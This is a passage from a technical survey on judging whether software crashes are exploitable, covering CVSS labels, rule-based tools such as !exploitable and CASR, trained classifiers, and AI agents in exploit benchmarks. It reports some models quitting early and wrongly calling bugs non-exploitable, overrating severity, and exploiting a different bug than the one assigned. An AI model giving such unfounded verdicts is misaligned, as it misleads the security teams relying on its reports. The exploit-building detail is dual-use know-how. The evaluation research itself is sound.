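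Zou and colleagues don't claim that all 183 bugs are exploitable, because a full exploit would also have to defeat defences that SyzScope ignores. They picked a few of the function-pointer cases and wrote three inputs that took control of the kernel's execution. The 16% is therefore an estimate of how often a bug with a mild report can cause worse corruption. It is probably an underestimate, because the search has a time limit.

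Ratings influence how soon developers act. In syzbot's history, fixes for out-of-bounds writes took an average of 29 days, compared with 89 for out-of-bounds reads. The bugs may differ in other ways, but a report that shows only the read could delay the fix for a serious bug by two months.

*GREBE* (2022) presents a fuzzing tool that looks for other errors a known kernel bug can cause. Across 60 bugs, it found more than two additional error behaviours per bug on average, and it found higher exploitation potential for 26 of the bugs. That share is much higher than SyzScope's, but the two tools tested different bugs and used different criteria, so neither result gives a general rate. Kernel vendors quickly adopted some of the patches after the researchers reported that earlier assessments had been wrong.

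A mistaken judgment about exploitability can last for years. *Towards Understanding and Reducing Exploitability of Linux Kernel Bugs* (Lin, 2023) describes CVE-2021-3715, a kernel bug that survived for more than six years. Developers considered the bug minor and the fix unimportant, and distributions left it unpatched for another year. Further work then showed that the bug could cause a use-after-free and was exploitable.

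In one ExploitGym case, a five-line script crashed the debug build of V8, a JavaScript engine, by failing one of that build's extra internal checks for developers. In the release build, which ordinary users run, the same script only produced a normal JavaScript error. The bug was a type confusion in one of V8's compilers. Starting from this script, GPT-5.4 achieved code execution on the release build with the mitigations off, but not with ASLR and the sandboxes on.

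An analyst who tested the script on the release build would have had good reason to close the report. Google's fuzzing service reported the bug in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorized an exploit for it.

### The labels in use

Anyone who wants to train or test an exploitability rating needs labels for many bugs, and most bugs have no exploit. Datasets therefore use substitutes that measure different things:

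| Label | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | Somebody reached the goal on a particular target | Missing for bugs nobody tried, and may rely on a different bug |
| CVSS score | How easily an attacker can reach the flaw, and the expected damage | The scorer assumes how far the damage can go |
| Vendor severity | The effect on the vendor's own products | May not apply to other products |
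| Expert opinion | What a reviewer expected | Can be wrong for years |
| Exploitation in the wild | Attackers used the bug and somebody noticed | Misses bugs that attackers ignored |
| Public exploit code | Somebody published code | The code may not work |
| CVE | Somebody registered the flaw | Developers can fix flaws without registering them |

#### Demonstrated exploits

The kernelCTF programme provides the clearest positive labels because participants attack a kernel image that Google supplies, with a known configuration. A similar programme, v8CTF, covers V8. Both programmes record the target, build, mitigations and attacker's position.

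The exploit must also use the bug that caused the crash. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 tasks, but only 120 of those exploits used the bug it had received. In the other 90, it usually found a more useful flaw nearby. Each of those 90 runs shows that the program was exploitable but doesn't establish whether the bug the model had received was.

#### Severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-572* gives a score of 8.8 to another libheif overflow, which lets an attacker write 64 chosen bytes past the end of a buffer. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, version 3.1 of the system calculates:

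```text
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))
exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
score          = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal
```

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0.56 if high and 0 if none. The other four factors cover network access, attack complexity, required privileges and whether a user must act. Here they multiply to an exploitability term of 2.84. The advisory rates all three losses as high, so the impact term is 5.87. Adding the two terms gives 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8.

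If the scorer had thought the overflow could only crash the program, C and I would be 0, the impact would fall to 3.60, and the score would be 6.5. The "exploitability" term would remain 2.84, because it measures how easily an attacker can deliver the input. The scorer's assumption about whether the corruption could give the attacker control affects the impact term instead. A classifier trained on CVSS scores would partly learn to reproduce such assumptions.

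The FFmpeg overflow also scores 8.8, although its discoverers ran code only without ASLR. The US cybersecurity agency CISA at least labels what people have demonstrated separately from what a flaw might allow. Its labels for an older libheif flaw, as listed in GCVE's *CVE-2024-41311* (2024), are "poc" for exploitation, "no" for automatable and "total" for technical impact.

A vendor's verdict on a flaw depends on which products the vendor ships. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-47247* describes a libheif flaw that can leak memory from an image server. Red Hat says that the flaw affects none of its currently supported products and that this assessment may change. A dataset that recorded this verdict as "harmless" would mislabel the flaw for anyone who runs libheif on such a server.

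#### Attacks in the wild

A bug can be exploitable even if no one has attacked it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report by the security company VulnCheck, counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI, of which attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%). The other 1,047 may also be exploitable, because attackers need only a few bugs that work on widely used, exposed systems. A third of all the newly exploited vulnerabilities in the report were in content management systems such as WordPress.

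The 1.3% figure is also low because many of the AI-found bugs were recent. In the first half of 2026, the median exploited vulnerability entered VulnCheck's list 80 days after its CVE appeared. Garrity finds the figure close to the overall rate of 1.4%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the overall rate divides all newly exploited vulnerabilities, including those with older CVEs, by the number of new CVEs. The 14 cases can't show whether AI-found bugs are more or less dangerous than others.

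Lists of exploited vulnerabilities are also incomplete. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines to attract attacks, and in those six months it saw attacks on 61 of the newly exploited vulnerabilities, only 12 of which were on CISA's official list. Any study that used CISA's list as its label would have counted the other 49 as unexploited. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, so it benefits from the comparison, but the gap is large.

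Public exploit code is an imperfect indicator of exploitability, with both false positives and false negatives. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers and attributes much of the year's growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of it nonfunctional or misleading. About a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities that ransomware groups used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

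#### A missing CVE

The absence of a CVE is weak evidence that a bug is harmless. According to Hacktron, libheif's developers had changed the vulnerable code a year before the attack on Discourse, but they didn't describe the change as a security fix and the bug received no CVE. Hacktron suggests this may be why Debian, whose packages Discourse used, was still shipping the vulnerable version.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, disputes part of this account. He checked it against security advisories and identifies the bug as CVE-2026-32882, published in May 2026 with a CVSS score of 7.1. He may have matched it to a similar flaw, or somebody may have registered the CVE well after the code changed. Discourse rated the image bug 8.8, according to TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026). Depending on its source, a dataset could therefore list this bug with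 no CVE, a score of 7.1 or a score of 8.8, even though an attacker could run code on the forum in every case.

An older kernel bug followed a similar course. Syzbot reported CVE-2019-2215, a use after free that could give attackers full control of most Android phones, and kernel developers fixed it in 52 days. Android kernels did not get the fix for over a year. Zou and colleagues recount that Google obtained the CVE only after catching attackers using the bug. Before then, a correct label would have been most useful, but one based on CVEs would have been wrong.

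### Running a benchmark without an answer key

ExploitGym avoids these substitutes by counting only demonstrated exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17.5%). But many of the tasks have no known exploit, and some of the bugs may not be exploitable, so the model's success rate on exploitable bugs is unknown.

A failure can have other causes. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons. Each model had only one attempt per task. An exploit that only leaked secrets, as a Heartbleed exploit does, would also count as a failure. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench instead grades partial progress on a scale of increasingly strong capabilities.

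Pooling the models' successes gives a better idea of how many tasks are solvable:

| Runs included | Tasks solved by at least one |
|---|---:|
| Mythos Preview, two hours | 157 |
| With GPT-5.5 | 186 |
| With the other five models | 190 |
| With six-hour runs by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 | 239 |

The total rose with every addition, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks late in its six-hour runs. So 239 is a lower bound on the number of exploitable bugs in the benchmark, apart from a few exploits that the judge may have wrongly credited. One model has probably already passed that number. The security vendor Penligent cites an OpenAI figure of 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in longer runs, which is about 303 successes if it covers all 898 tasks.

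The total number of exploitable bugs is hard to estimate statistically. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice, multiplying the two catches, and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. The two best models solved 157 and 120 tasks, 91 of them in common, so this method gives an estimate of 207 exploitable bugs, fewer than the agents have already exploited. The method assumes that the two catches are independent, but both models tend to solve the easy tasks, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small.

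An exploit exists for every kernelCTF task, so an agent that fails one under the same conditions has missed an exploitable bug. Scoring these tasks separately would show how often agents miss bugs that people have already exploited, though the measured rate could be too low if models remember the published write-ups.

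## Rating exploitability by rules and trained classifiers

Trying to exploit a crash can take hours of computing or weeks of an expert's time, and a fuzzing campaign may produce thousands of crashes, so developers first want a quick estimate of how exploitable each one is. One of the earliest tools to provide this was !exploitable (pronounced "bang exploitable"), which Microsoft released in 2009 as an extension to its Windows debugger, WinDbg. According to Microsoft's *The History of the !exploitable Crash Analyzer* (2009), the tool grew out of the fuzzing of Windows Vista, which took 14 months and over 350 million test runs. It rates crashes as Exploitable, Probably Exploitable, Probably Not Exploitable or Unknown (Shirk, *!exploitable crash analyzer now available*, 2009).

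### How !exploitable rates a crash

The tool examines only the crashed process, not the source code or the input file. It reads the exception type, the processor's registers and the instructions in the basic block (a stretch of code with no jumps into or out of its middle) where the crash occurred.

In *Program Crash Analysis* (2012), Krohn-Hansen derived !exploitable's rules from its source code. The tool tries about 40 rules in a fixed order. A match with a final rule settles the rating, but a later match may replace the rating given by a provisional rule. The table lists some of the rules in their original order. An access violation is the Windows equivalent of a segmentation fault.

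| Rule | Rating | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal instruction | Exploitable | yes |
| Heap corruption | Exploitable | yes |
| Write violation away from address zero | Exploitable | yes |
| Write violation near address zero | Probably Exploitable | yes |
| Read violation while fetching the next instruction | Exploitable | yes |
| Tainted data controls which code runs next | Probably Exploitable | yes |
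| Tainted data controls a later write address | Probably Exploitable | yes |
| Read violation near address zero | Probably Not Exploitable | no |
| Division by zero | Probably Not Exploitable | no |
| Tainted data may become a return value | Unknown | no |
| Any other read violation | Unknown | yes |

Manès and colleagues explain that a crash on an illegal instruction ranks high on the assumption that an attacker diverted the program to the wrong place. A crash from accessing an address near zero ranks lower because programs commonly set a pointer to zero when it points to nothing. In Microsoft's *Crash Course*, an analyst reads the instructions before such a crash and finds that the program itself set the register to zero. If an attacker can't influence that value, the crash can't lead to code execution by itself.

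Data is "tainted" if an attacker may control it. A full taint analysis marks every byte of the input and follows the copies through the whole run. Miller, Caballero and colleagues (2010), in *Crash analysis with BitBlaze*, point out that !exploitable instead treats all data as tainted and examines only the current basic block. After a failed read, !exploitable checks what the next instructions would have done with the value. If they would have used it as the address of a function to call, the tool rates the crash Probably Exploitable.

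The tool can change a provisional rating. In one example, Adobe Reader crashed when it tried to read from address zero, which on its own would be rated Probably Not Exploitable. The tool rated the crash Unknown instead because the function might have returned the value it was trying to read.

### The header bug gets all four ratings

Suppose the file reader with the header bug runs on Windows without a sanitizer. The copy in `read_body` writes 65,536 bytes past the end of its buffer, and somewhere behind the buffer is a record that contains a pointer. Depending on the heap layout and the bytes in the file, the program could fail in any of these ways:

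| Failure | Matching rule | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The copy runs off the end of the heap | Write violation away from zero | Exploitable |
| `free(names)` detects the damaged heap | Heap corruption | Exploitable |
| The overflow fills the pointer with zeros, and the program reads through it | Read violation near zero | Probably Not Exploitable |
| The overflow fills the pointer with other bytes, and the program reads through it | Any other read violation | Unknown |
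| As above, but the program would next have called the value it read | Tainted data controls which code runs next | Probably Exploitable |

In the third and fourth rows, the program doesn't use the value again within the block. The root cause in every row is the same truncation in `parse_header`, and an attacker could do the same things with it in each case.

The case in the third row could easily arise in ordinary triage. An analyst who simplifies the crashing file by replacing its body with zeros may change the rating from Unknown to Probably Not Exploitable. An attacker would instead try to fill the pointer with a valid address, and then the read wouldn't fail.

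Krohn-Hansen's results include real cases much like this. He fuzzed Ghostscript, a PostScript interpreter, and listed the rating and stack hashes of each distinct crash. Two crashes have the same hash for the entire call stack, including the position within each function. One is rated Probably Not Exploitable because the failed read was near address zero, and the other is rated Unknown. In another group, the top five functions match, but two crashes are rated Unknown and a third, a failed write, is rated Exploitable. Matching stacks don't prove a common cause, but a developer who opened only the crashes with high ratings could miss that these might be related.

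### What CrashWrangler, the GDB plugin and CASR changed

Apple's CrashWrangler applied the same approach to Mac OS X, and the "exploitable" plugin for the GDB debugger applied it to Linux. On Linux, the C library reports heap damage like the header bug's by aborting the program. A failed internal check can end a program with the same signal, so a rater needs other evidence, such as the functions on the stack, to tell the two apart.

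CASR, the open-source tool that also clusters crashes by stack trace, made larger changes. It places each crash in a named class and assigns the class to a severity group, so a developer can see from the class name the reason for a rating such as "Probably Exploitable". Some classes come from the GDB plugin, according to *Severity Classes* in CASR's documentation. One is `SegFaultOnPc`, in which the program fails to access the address of its next instruction, a sign that an attacker may control where execution goes. Another is `ReturnAv`, a crash on a return instruction, which suggests a corrupted stack. ISP RAS, the Russian research institute that developed CASR, describes 23 classes for crash dumps on Linux.

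CASR accepts sanitizer reports as well as debugger output. For the header bug, an ASan report would give the kind of error, whether the access was a read or a write, and the size of the block, none of which a rater can read directly from the registers. According to *casr 2.13.0*, the tool also handles crashes in languages such as Java, Python, Go and Rust.

CASR has a "not exploitable" group, a stronger verdict than Microsoft's "probably not". ISP RAS describes this group as denial-of-service errors, meaning that an attacker could stop the program but do no more. A single crash can rarely establish that the attacker is limited in this way. The read through a zeroed pointer looks like a denial of service, but the overflow behind it can also write chosen bytes elsewhere on the heap.

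### Why the rules misjudge crashes

A rule rates one crash on one input, at the point where the program stopped. Miller and colleagues explain that an invalid read is not exploitable by itself but may lead to an invalid write, or to nothing, if the program continues. The crashed process doesn't show which would have happened, because the later instructions never ran. SyzScope explored what could happen beyond that point with Linux kernel bugs.

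Ratings can also be too high. When a memory copy fails, an attacker might control the destination, the source address, the length or some combination. Microsoft explains that !exploitable rates the crash as if the attacker controlled all three, and that its engineers accepted the resulting false alarms because such coding errors are serious anyway. In the header bug, the attacker chooses the length and the bytes copied, but not the address of the buffer. The attacker therefore has less control than the rating is based on, though the bug may still be exploitable.

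The presumption is more reasonable for a fuzzer's crashes, since the fuzzer supplies data the same way an attacker would. For a crash on a customer's computer, nobody may know whether outside data was involved. Microsoft's engineers therefore recommend adding the condition "if an attacker controlled the source data to the faulting instruction" when reading such a rating. Their rules also ignore mitigations, so the header bug would get the same rating with address randomization on or off.

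Sometimes a high rating is correct for the wrong reason. Miller and colleagues traced another Adobe Reader crash in which the program called an invalid address. It had calculated the address from an uninitialized stack variable that still held an old return address. The value didn't come from the file, but the researchers considered the bug exploitable in general because an attacker may be able to arrange what an earlier function leaves on the stack.

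The rules also reflect what attackers could do when engineers wrote them. David Weinstein, who wrote !exploitable, said when it launched that the importance of different kinds of flaw changes as attackers become better at exploiting them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft to launch exploitability analysis tool*.

### How accurate are the ratings?

An error rate requires a set of crashes with known exploitability, and the early tests didn't have one.

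| Crashes | Tool | Ratings | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 distinct crashes in Adobe Reader | !exploitable | 4 Exploitable, 8 Probably Exploitable, 17 Unknown, 4 Probably Not Exploitable | Taint analysis of some crashes |
| 62 distinct crashes in Ghostscript | !exploitable | Under 10% Exploitable or Probably Exploitable | None for exploitability |
| 220–280 distinct crashes in Apple's Preview | Apple's tools | Over 60 exploitable | None |

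The tool could not rate 17 of the 33 Adobe Reader crashes, the most obvious weakness in those results. In Ghostscript, 87% of all crashes, counting repeats, were rated Unknown.

Miller and colleagues used their analysis platform, BitBlaze, to examine the Adobe Reader crashes rated Unknown. BitBlaze records a run and traces values back to their origin, so it can show whether an address of zero came from the file. This let them quickly set aside six of the 17 crashes, though they say it gives more certainty, not proof. Another crash rated Unknown turned out to be exploitable, so the rating tool missed at least one serious bug. They did not systematically check the 12 crashes with high ratings, so their results don't give a false-alarm rate.

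Miller and colleagues estimate that a complicated vulnerability can take from a day to a week to diagnose. At that pace, diagnosing the 60 crashes flagged in Preview would take one person from 12 working weeks to more than a year. It is unknown how many of the crashes were serious. Miller and colleagues cite a separate fuzzing campaign on Microsoft Word in which only four of 61 groups of crashes turned out to be critical vulnerabilities, but the proportion may differ for Preview.

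In their 2019 survey, Manès and colleagues noted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated whether !exploitable, CrashWrangler and the GDB plugin were correct.

More thorough analysis helps but takes longer. !exploitable produces a rating almost at once, whereas recording a run of Adobe Reader could take several hours. Microsoft later built VulnScan, which combines taint tracking with recorded runs. *VulnScan automated triage and root cause analysis of memory corruption issues* (2017) gives a success rate of about 85% over ten months of memory-corruption reports for Microsoft's browsers and Office. That rate is for triage as a whole, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of exploitability ratings.

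A rating can also filter crashes for a stronger test. In *Метод оценки эксплуатируемости программных дефектов* ("a method for assessing the exploitability of software defects"), Fedotov (2016) first classifies crashes and then tries to generate exploits automatically.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

Researchers can train a model on crashes with known outcomes instead of writing rules. In *A systematic review of fuzzing based on machine learning techniques*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2019) found 29 papers that applied machine learning to fuzzing, three of them about exploitability.

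ExploitMeter combines two kinds of evidence by Bayesian updating. It makes an initial estimate from features of the program that it can extract without running it, then adjusts the estimate using exploitability verdicts from fuzzing. Suppose the initial probability that a program is exploitable is 20%. A fuzzer then finds a crash with a high rating, which happens for 80% of exploitable programs and 30% of the others. The new probability is

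```text
0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%
```

If the rating tool gives a high rating to 60% of the harmless programs, the same crash raises the probability only to 25%. The calculation is therefore only as accurate as the error rates it uses, and those rates are largely unknown for the rule-based tools.

Exniffer uses a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin. Its features come from the memory dump at the crash and from the processor's debugging extensions, which can record recent jumps. These jumps give Exniffer a short history of the execution before the crash, which !exploitable lacks. If the header bug causes a crash late, though, the recorded jumps would probably all be inside `free`, long after the truncation.

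Zhang and Thing's method uses a much longer history, a trace of the whole run. It counts n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive entries in the trace. In the trace A, B, A, B, C, for example, the pair AB occurs twice and the pairs BA and BC once each. The method hashes these counts into a list of fixed length so that long and short runs can be compared. An online classifier then learns from one crash at a time, so it can be updated with new crashes without retraining from the start.

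Trained classifiers need labels, but most bugs have no demonstrated exploit. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 crashes, of which 100 are exploitable, but people have published exploits for only 40. The researchers label those 40 "exploitable" and the rest, including the other 60 exploitable crashes, "not exploitable".

| Classifier | Crashes it flags | Accuracy by the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
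| Always right | 100 | 94% | 100% |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 96% | 90% |

Under these labels, 60 correct warnings count as mistakes, so the perfect classifier scores lower than the useless one. Wang, Jia and colleagues list unbalanced training samples among the limitations of machine learning in fuzzing. This example shows why accuracy alone is a poor summary of results on such data. The share of known exploitable bugs that a classifier catches would be more informative here, since it is 100% for the perfect classifier and 0% for the useless one.

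A classifier trained on ratings from a rule-based tool such as !exploitable could agree with them almost perfectly and still repeat every mistake the tool makes, including the low rating for a zeroed pointer. High accuracy on those labels would show only that the classifier had learned the tool's rules.

Fuzzers often produce many inputs that trigger the same bug. If some of these go into a classifier's training set and others into its test set, the classifier can score well by recognizing a bug it saw in training. To measure how well it rates new bugs, researchers have to put all crashes from one bug in the same set.

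### The tools still in use in 2026

CASR is the clearest example of a rating tool that is still maintained. Its library, libcasr, still contains the severity classes in version 2.13.1, and the tool can upload new crashes to DefectDojo, a platform where security teams track vulnerabilities. Severity estimation is an optional part of the library, so a team can use CASR to collect and group crashes without rating them. At least the classes that CASR took from the GDB plugin are still available.

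Stevens (2018), in *!exploitable Crash Analyzer*, found that !exploitable often failed to load because the computer lacked a 2012 version of a Microsoft runtime library. He rebuilt the extension from its public source code so that it no longer needed the library. He did not change the rules, so his version gives the same ratings as the original. It is unclear whether anyone still relies on CrashWrangler.

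## Exploitability verdicts by language models

Tools such as !exploitable and CASR rate a crash by the state of the process when it stopped. An agent that has diagnosed the crash can work forward from the faulty line to what an attacker controls, then run the program on new inputs to check its reasoning. Its verdict can therefore describe the bug, not just one of the crashes it can cause.

### From the faulty line to the attacker's control

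The header bug could get any of !exploitable's four ratings, depending on where the program failed after the overflow. An agent that traced all of those crashes to the truncation on line 8 would have no reason to rate them differently. It could also replace the tool's assumptions about the attacker with facts from the code:

| Part of the copy | Rated by !exploitable as if | What the code allows |
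|---|---|---|
| Destination | the attacker chose it | `malloc` chooses the address; the attacker chooses only the block's size |
| Source address | the attacker chose it | The address is fixed, but the attacker wrote the bytes stored there |
| Length | the attacker chose it | Any length, if the file really contains that many bytes |
| Distance past the end | not considered | Always a multiple of 65,536 bytes |

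The last row holds because the buffer size is the remainder when the body length is divided by 65,536. A body of 131,080 bytes gets an 8-byte buffer and overflows it by 131,072 bytes. An attacker can't overwrite just the next few bytes, and the program may well crash from the wider damage before an exploit can work. This makes an exploit harder to build but doesn't rule one out. The agent can confirm the arithmetic by making files of several lengths and printing both fields in a debugger. A careful verdict would be that anyone who supplies a file can write chosen bytes past a heap buffer, but nobody has yet shown that this is enough to run code.

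A wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong verdict. Anyone who accepted explanation C, which attributed the overflow to a header that overstates the body's length, would conclude that the attacker can choose the overflow distance freely, and so would overrate the bug. Bai and colleagues warn that a model reasoning over a trace without grounding may invent an explanation.

Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of vulnerabilities found by its Claude models lists CVE-2026-6039, which closely resembles the header bug, as medium severity. In this bug, LibreOffice converts a 32-bit number to 16 bits while importing a drawing and then overflows a heap buffer.

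No published study appears to compare a language model's ratings with those of CASR or !exploitable on the same crashes. ExploitGym would be a good starting point, because agents have already exploited many of the bugs in its ordinary programs. A comparison on those exploited bugs would show how many each method underrates. It couldn't measure false alarms, because nobody knows which of the remaining bugs are harmless.

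### Four ways to ask

| Form of verdict | Question for the model | Possible answer for the header bug |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Is this crash exploitable? | Exploitable |
| Ranking | Which of these 50 crashes should we examine first? | Third |
| Reasoned severity | What could an attacker do, and under what conditions? | Write chosen bytes past a heap buffer, if strangers supply the files; high severity |
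| Attempt | Can you build an exploit? | A working exploit, or none after two hours |

An exploitability label is easy to produce and score, but it omits the conditions under which a bug can be exploited. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) uses four labels to preserve some of this information. "Conditionally exploitable" means that the weakness needs particular inputs, and "library risk" means that a program includes a dangerous library but exposes no exploitable path to it. If the label indicates exploitability, the agent tries to trigger the weakness in an isolated container where it can do so safely. Labels can also strongly affect a benchmark score. In the Windows kernel benchmark by Kim and colleagues, a bug that the judge labels as privilege escalation counts as much as 16 bugs labelled as denial of service.

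A ranking doesn't need an absolute scale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude to grade a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Agents then searched the top-graded files first. The same approach could order a queue of crashes, though the first crash might still be harmless.

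A severity rating that includes its reasoning takes longer to read, but a reviewer can find any step that is wrong. The model should check early whether the real program can reach the crash. In *FalseCrashReducer* (2025), agents do this by reading the callers of the crashing function. Together with better harnesses, this check cut reported crashes by more than half on 1,500 functions.

A successful exploitation attempt is the strongest evidence that a bug is exploitable. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, such as a sanitizer crash in a test harness, from a proof of exploitability, which demonstrates an attacker's capability against a deployed system. Lee and Brumley suggest also using attempts to prioritize reports, based on how far an agent gets with each one in a fixed number of turns.

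### Bugs written off too early

An agent that decides a bug can't be exploited has little reason to keep trying. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues read the ExploitGym runs, they found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after reaching this verdict. The averages for time and model calls show the pattern clearly for Opus 4.7:

| Model | Tasks solved | Minutes per solved task | Minutes per task, all tasks | Model calls per task, all tasks |
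|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 22.1 | 14.4 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 18.1 | 66.7 | 286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 51.1 | 75.6 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 49.6 | 69.8 | 375 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 54.7 | 102.1 | 289 |

Of the seven models tested, only Opus 4.7 spent less time on average across all tasks than across the tasks it solved. The others spent longer on the tasks they failed. Gemini's early exits show up only in the logs, because its averages look normal.

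Opus 4.7 may not have missed many exploits by quitting early. The older Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its exploits in the first 30 minutes and almost no more when it had six hours. The gap between seven and 15 successes could also be due to chance (p = 0.13, treating the two counts as independent). Because of the early exits, the researchers ran Opus 4.7 below its maximum reasoning effort, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

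Giving up early can still lead to a seriously wrong verdict on the bug. All the runs together exploited 239 of the bugs, including about 232 that Opus 4.7 failed to exploit. Whenever it called one of those 232 non-exploitable, it was wrong, even if it could never have written the exploit itself. It may have been right about some of the bugs that no run exploited. For a triage team, "not exploitable" from such a run means only that it found no exploit in about a quarter of an hour.

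### Ratings that are too high

The opposite error floods software maintainers with alarming reports. According to Sims's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, by 2025 fewer than 5% of reports to the bug bounty for curl, a data-transfer tool, were confirmed vulnerabilities, down from more than 15% before AI-written reports became common. The figure covers all reports, so it doesn't measure any model's error rate. Apple responded to a similar flood by limiting how many reports a researcher can have open. The limit delayed reports from the security company Bynario, including one of a macOS exploit that could run commands with full system privileges.

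Models also overrate bugs that are real. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight models to score 240 bug-bounty reports on the CVSS scale. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Every combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The models date from early 2025 or before, and many of the reports concern web flaws, so the percentages may not apply to current models or to memory-safety bugs.

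Feng and colleagues' explanation probably applies. A high score needs only one plausible path to serious harm, while a low score requires that no such path exists, which a report rarely establishes. The models also tended to treat harm that a flaw "could lead to" as harm that had already happened. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, made a similar mistake on a report that somebody could change an account's e-mail address without a password. The reporter had not claimed that an attacker could take over the account, but the model inferred it and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers separated the reporter's claims from the observed effects, the model's score fell to 4.2.

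Restricting a model to the observed effect can make it underrate a bug. For the header bug in an ordinary build, the observed effect may be an abort inside `free`, which looks like a denial of service. Feng and colleagues propose rating the capability the attacker has just after triggering the flaw. In this case, the attacker can write 65,536 or more chosen bytes past the buffer.

A model that correctly describes what a bug lets an attacker do can still overrate its severity if it sees only the source code, because network rules and other defences outside the code may block the attack. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) gives this reason for not treating its models' severity ratings as calibrated.

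### How often people agree with the model

Anthropic has published the largest comparison of model and human severity ratings. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's vulnerability reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, however, outsiders still could not tell how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable.

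By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard covered 1,868 findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, with severity ratings from both the model and an outside security firm:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

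Claude's severity rating matches the firm's for 88.0% of the findings and is within one level for 97.9%. Always answering "high" would have matched 65.4%. Cohen's kappa is 0.78, so the agreement is well above chance. Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firm did and 56 lower. The firms confirmed only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings. Anthropic explains that the firms consider each project's own severity rules, which the model doesn't have.

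The agreement is probably lower on unfiltered findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026 update) covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real vulnerabilities and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. So 69% of the real vulnerabilities kept a high or critical rating, compared with 96% (1,373 of 1,430) in the November table.

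Better models may explain part of that difference, but selection may too. The table includes only findings that Anthropic has disclosed or plans to disclose, with priority given to those of critical and high severity, so bugs that the reviewers downgraded are less likely to appear. For a team that receives a model's raw list, 62.4% is the more useful figure.

### How Mozilla filters its findings

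Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer to separate real memory errors from invented ones, then gave each report to a final agent that judged whether the bug was "real and interesting". Mozilla, which develops Firefox, also relies on running code but treats severity differently.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that earlier trials, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. The current agents must build and run a test case, which eliminates claims that they can't reproduce. Each agent works on one file in its own virtual machine. The pipeline then compares the findings with known bugs, and engineers triage, fix and test the bugs found. For bugs that would let an attacker escape Firefox's sandbox, the agent may modify the sandboxed process to simulate one the attacker already controls.

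Mozilla's developers generally rate a bug's severity without building an exploit. If AddressSanitizer reports a symptom such as a use after free or an out-of-bounds access, they assume that an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort. They rate the bug high if normal browsing can trigger it, and moderate if the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps. Of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, 180 were rated high, 80 moderate and 11 low. These ratings are therefore not evidence that the model can judge exploitability. Anthropic's separate test on Firefox 147 measured whether its models could build exploits, but Mozilla doesn't wait for a working exploit before fixing a bug.

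Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a more ambitious use of model verdicts, mostly outside memory safety. The software company's triage agent matched its engineers' decisions on 85% of 764 bug-bounty reports with known outcomes, at about $2 per report. It identifies the realistic attacker and checks whether the flaw gives them anything they don't already have. It rejects about 70% of reports at this stage, so a rule that rejected everything might also match the engineers fairly often. A person still makes the final decision.

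### What each error costs

Whether a team should trust a label, demand an exploit or investigate everything depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 crashes, of which 100 are exploitable, and the team can choose between three rules:

| Rule | Exploitable, flagged | Exploitable, dismissed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, dismissed | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag only if the agent builds an exploit | 30 | 70 | 0 | 900 | 93% |
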